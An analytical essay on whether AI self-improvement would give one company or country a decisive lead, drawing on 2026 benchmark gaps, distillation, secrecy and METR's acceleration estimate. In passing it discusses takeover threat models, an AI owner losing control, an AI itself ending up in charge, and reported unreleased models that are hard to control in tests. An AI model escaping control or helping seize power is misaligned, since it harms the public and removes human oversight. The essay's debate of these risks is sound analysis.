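There are good reasons to think the estimates of r are too high. They come from years in which companies were also buying far more computing power, and some of the apparent progress in software may have come from that extra power. The transformer design, for instance, gives much larger gains at large scale than at small scale. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. The estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run.

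Experiments may be a harder limit, because even a million AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues conclude from the little data available that software alone can't produce an explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, but nobody knows how widely this will work. If experiments are the limit, owning the most chips will matter more than having a head start in software.

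### Software alone, or chips and factories too

A lead also matters less if the leader needs other people's help to keep improving. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI.

| What AI improves | Main delay in the loop | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Whose cooperation it needs |
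|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | About 65% | Also the chip industry in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | Also mining, construction and energy firms, probably including China and the Gulf states |

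The percentages are rough judgements, and they ignore regulation and war. They count against a distributed explosion, because the software loop, which has the shortest delay and which AI will probably automate first, also needs the fewest people. A company with enough chips could run it alone. If the loop is strong enough, Forethought thinks power could end up with one country or even one company.

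If better software alone isn't enough to sustain the explosion, progress has to wait for better chips or more of them, and the owners of the chip factories have some influence over it. A rival three months behind also has plenty of time to catch up, because new factories take years to build. An explosion that runs through the whole industrial base would have many participants, but it could still become extremely fast in the end, since robots that build factories can also build more robots.

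The loops may also run one after another. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold and then stalls, and slower growth through chips follows much later. Like the ceiling in the two-project model, the stall lets the other projects catch up. In another scenario, software improves a millionfold or more within months, and the leader uses the improved software to shorten delays in chipmaking before the software gains run out. A lead that began in software could then carry over into hardware.

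### From better AI to military dominance

Being 64 times as good at AI research doesn't make a country 64 times as strong in war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that military strength depends heavily on how many drones and other weapons a country has, and that robotics has improved more slowly than software. They doubt that any level of AI beats the level just below it. Overcoming a rival's nuclear weapons might take a lead of fifteen levels.

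The rival would also try to reduce the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judge that AI companies reach only the second or third of five levels of computer security, where the fifth would keep out the most determined state. A state that steals the leader's model is then behind only by the time since the theft. A state that can't steal the model may sabotage or bomb the data centre, and it has most reason to do so when it believes the leader is about to win. Neither theft nor attack is certain to work, though, because better AI may also help the leader defend its computers.

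A company might need much less than military dominance for its lead to be decisive. Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he didn't think a company could. Kokotajlo answered that he was imagining a company taking over the US government from inside, through AI-assisted lobbying and activism and perhaps some dirty tricks, rather than fighting it. The company would have to outwit officials and other lobbyists, which it could do without building weapons.

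Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that an explosion fast enough to produce a decisive lead also makes the AI's owner more likely to lose control of it, and that a country that has lost control of its AI has no advantage. This is a strong argument against racing but a weaker one against a local explosion, because in Bostrom's account the AI itself can end up in charge.

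## How do the leading AI projects stand in 2026?

By public measures, several AI companies are advancing almost side by side. The small gaps between them favour a distributed intelligence explosion, but some of Yudkowsky's other conditions have shifted towards a local one since 2013.

| Condition | The industry in 2026 | Which outcome it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility of designs | Most leading models are transformers, but separately trained models can't swap what they have learned | Distributed, strongly for methods and weakly for learned content |
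| Secrecy | The leading companies keep their best methods to themselves, while others give their models away | Local, moderately |
| Number of projects | Three companies at the front, several more within about six months | Local, weakly |
| Source of improvements | Each company learns from others but relies more and more on its own AI | Local, moderately and increasingly |
| A large mind | Companies run many copies of one model, and nobody knows whether a much larger system would split | Neither |
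| Size of leads | Weeks among the top companies, months to the best open-weight model | Distributed, strongly for released models |
| Catch-up | Followers advance cheaply, and no leader has stopped them | Distributed, strongly |

### Gaps between released models

In October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Both had 169 points and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. To convert that gap into time, we can use a May calculation by Epoch AI, the research group that runs the index. Open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone may download and run) had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of eight points, or four months. At that rate, two points a month, Google was about six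 weeks behind. Even the order of the three models is uncertain, because the confidence interval for a single model can be ten points wide.

A six-week lead gives a company little advantage today, but that advantage could grow. Under the formula for two identical projects, with r at 1.5, the leader would be 1.4 times as capable as its rival a year before the formula's end date and about 16 times as capable one month before. So the fact that the companies are nearly equal now doesn't rule out a local explosion.

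*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and measures the open-weight lag in days. The lag at launch is the time between the first day the public could use a proprietary model with at least the same score and the day the open-weight model became available. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 4 November with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by one day every day and falls when someone releases a better open-weight model, so any single figure depends on the date. Raschka's figures for the lag at launch, from 2024 to 2026, range from 64 to 175 days and show no clear trend.

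The lag also depends on the skill being tested. In October the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six or seven months earlier. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested an earlier GLM model and found it about four months behind on narrow tasks and seven on longer simulated attacks. A follower that looks close on short tests may be further behind on long projects, which make up most of AI research.

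Yudkowsky's local scenario includes a sudden jump in ability that only the leader makes. In April 2026, Anthropic had only a small lead over OpenAI in cybersecurity, although its Claude Mythos Preview looked like such a jump when Epoch AI put it about seven months ahead of the trend in that field. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and it scores 162 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview.

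All these lags are based only on released models. A company may finish a model months before releasing it to the public, and its rivals may wait more or less time, so the real gap may be larger or smaller than the gap between release dates.

Discoveries raise the same difficulty. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. This conjecture from the late 1970s implies that some formulas that are short to write down take impossibly many additions and multiplications to compute. By that day, both companies evidently had systems that could prove it. One of them may have found its proof much earlier and held it back until it heard about the other's, though the risk of losing the credit was a reason not to wait long.

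### What spreads, and what companies keep to themselves

Anthropic is the clearest case of knowledge moving with people. Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice-president of research, founded it in 2021 with several OpenAI colleagues, and the two companies are now level. Meta tried to catch up by hiring a group of OpenAI researchers in mid-2025. In April 2026 its Muse Spark model scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, against 158 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which was a month older. Meta was also spending heavily on chips, so we can't credit the new staff with all of its progress. By October, all the front-runners Mantell and Stewart list came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

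Rivals can also work out an unpublished method on their own. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept the training method secret. 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its weights and method.

A follower can also save work by training on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. To measure the benefit, DeepSeek trained one mid-sized model by trial and error and another, from the same starting point, on answers from its much larger R1. The first solved 47% of the problems from a difficult mathematics contest, and the second solved 73%. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Outsiders can't tell how much of the ability of Moonshot's Kimi,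 if any, came from Claude. Distillation helps a follower get closer to the leader, but distillation alone can't put it in front, because it requires access to a better model.

These channels reduce the computing power needed to catch up. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, a score of 148, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained its model with about an eleventh of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but even if it is several times too high, Moonshot came close to GPT-5 within six months using much less computing power.

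The leading companies try to slow this spread. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's research from the inside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to remove it. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". They include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

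Anthropic clearly thinks its rivals could use this information. The best open-weight models have mostly been three or four months behind the leading models, and part of that lag must come from the leaders' larger supply of chips. As a rough estimate, keeping such information secret has therefore probably gained the leaders less than four months over developers of open-weight models, judging by released models. Secrecy could gain them more if AI systems start to make discoveries faster than rivals can reproduce them.

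Some newer secrets are discoveries made by the models themselves. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had restricted access to information about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography. These findings don't help either company build a better model, but they give both companies knowledge their competitors lack.

### AlphaFold, a large lead that lasted months

Yudkowsky has long used protein folding as an example of a problem whose solution might suddenly make an AI powerful. In a 2008 essay he imagined an AI that solves the problem, orders custom-made proteins by email and uses them to build molecular machines. In 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, largely solved one part of the problem, predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence.

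Researchers test predictions of protein shapes in CASP, a contest held every two years. The organisers hand out sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 placed the protein's backbone to within about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom, on a typical target, while the next best method was off by 2.8 ångströms. In the overall ranking, which adds up how far each group beat the average, DeepMind had 244 points and the runner-up, David Baker's group at the University of Washington, had 91.

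DeepMind outlined its approach at the contest's conference. Baker's group used the outline to build RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The group published RoseTTAFold in July 2021, the same day DeepMind published its full method and code. DeepMind stayed out of the 2022 contest, where most of the top groups used versions of AlphaFold 2. In May 2024 DeepMind described AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, but at first withheld the code. The start-up Chai Discovery and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had models of similar accuracy by that November.

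In both cases, a large lead in capability amounted to a lead of well under a year. Rivals could see that the problem was solvable and had at least an outline of the solution. DeepMind could have published less, but its lead gave it no way to hold the others back. The case is weaker evidence about an AI that does AI research, because a program that predicts protein shapes can't use its predictions to design a better program, so nothing made DeepMind's lead grow while the others were catching up.

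### How much do the companies' own AI systems speed them up?

AI that helps build AI does provide such feedback. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic concluded that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 narrow kinds of work. Claude investigated how the company carried out each kind, and a separate Claude model then graded it on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" at the second-highest level, where it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person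 supervises. None of the work reached the top level.

Claude graded its own contribution, which is a reason for caution. The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster the company moves, since the remaining tasks may delay everything else. One of those tasks is choosing what to try next. Anthropic tested Claude against human researchers at difficult points in real projects, and Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

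METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

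If Anthropic alone had doubled its speed a year ago, it would now be ahead of any rival that started level with it by about a year's progress at the old pace. The public scores show a much smaller change. In the autumn of 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind GPT-5, and in October 2026 the two companies were level. So either OpenAI has sped up nearly as much, or Anthropic's gains are mostly in unreleased models, or METR's estimate is too high. Some evidence supports the first explanation. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, interviewed in Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, points to OpenAI's data showing that its researchers' spending on Codex, its coding agent, doubled every month. He adds that they may just have switched from ChatGPT, and he doesn't think the companies' published figures are strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration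 is close.

There is also evidence that the leading companies have made large gains they haven't released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described unreleased models at both companies that are far more powerful than the public ones and hard to control in tests. One of these, a research version of Claude, produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought for more than 150 years. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

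That would bring the industry closer to Hanson's imaginary company UberTool, which kept its best tools for itself. Rivals couldn't distil a model they had no access to, and nobody outside could measure how far ahead it was. But since Anthropic and OpenAI both have such models, keeping them internal would mainly separate the two from everyone else. Mills's sources don't show which of the two is ahead.

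### The case that the feedback is too weak

The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that any project is close to an explosion. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he calculates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That would put Yudkowsky's k, the average number of further improvements each improvement leads to, at roughly 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.2, a hundred improvements made by people would lead to only about 25 more in total.

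Naam argues that real research is much harder than benchmarks, and that the returns from using more AI diminish sharply. He also argues that ideas get harder to find, so companies need exponentially more resources, and perhaps better AI, just to maintain their present pace. If so, automating research could offset the growing difficulty without speeding up progress.

Naam also wrote in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. Five weeks later METR published its estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace, which weakens the claim that AI is only helping companies maintain their pace. It doesn't refute his main conclusion, because the pace can double once and then hold steady. The estimate also comes from benchmark tasks with clear answers, while Naam's doubts are about research without clear answers.

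If Naam is right, neither kind of explosion will happen soon, but a few companies could still end up in front, because only the richest can keep paying when each advance costs more than the last. AI development would then be concentrated without the high returns on cognitive reinvestment that were Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting a single winner.

### What would pacing do to the leads?

In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of their models, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In a second essay in November, he proposed that the law require companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

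An equal wait for everyone wouldn't directly change time leads. If Anthropic reaches a new model six weeks before Google, it also finishes its wait six weeks earlier. But the wait would set a minimum length for each turn of the feedback loop, which by Ord's reasoning rules out runaway growth to infinity. A six-week lead would then always be less than one generation of AI, which limits how large a capability lead it could become. Followers could also use the extra time to hire people and rebuild methods.

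OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different rule on 30 November. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The leader would have to stop at a limit while its rivals caught up, and the first company with adequate safeguards would move ahead. In 2013 Yudkowsky worried that a careful project would lose time proving that each change was safe, but under this rule its competitors would have to prove safety too.

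Both plans depend on who takes part. If the leading companies stopped completely and Moonshot kept up its pace, it would catch up with their released models in about three months, although it might slow down too if it relies on their work. A rule that covered only releases would be worse, because companies could keep building stronger models for their own use, and the real gaps would grow even as the gaps between released models shrank. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, where they could see such a gap, but METR's redacted report shows that they might not be free to describe it.
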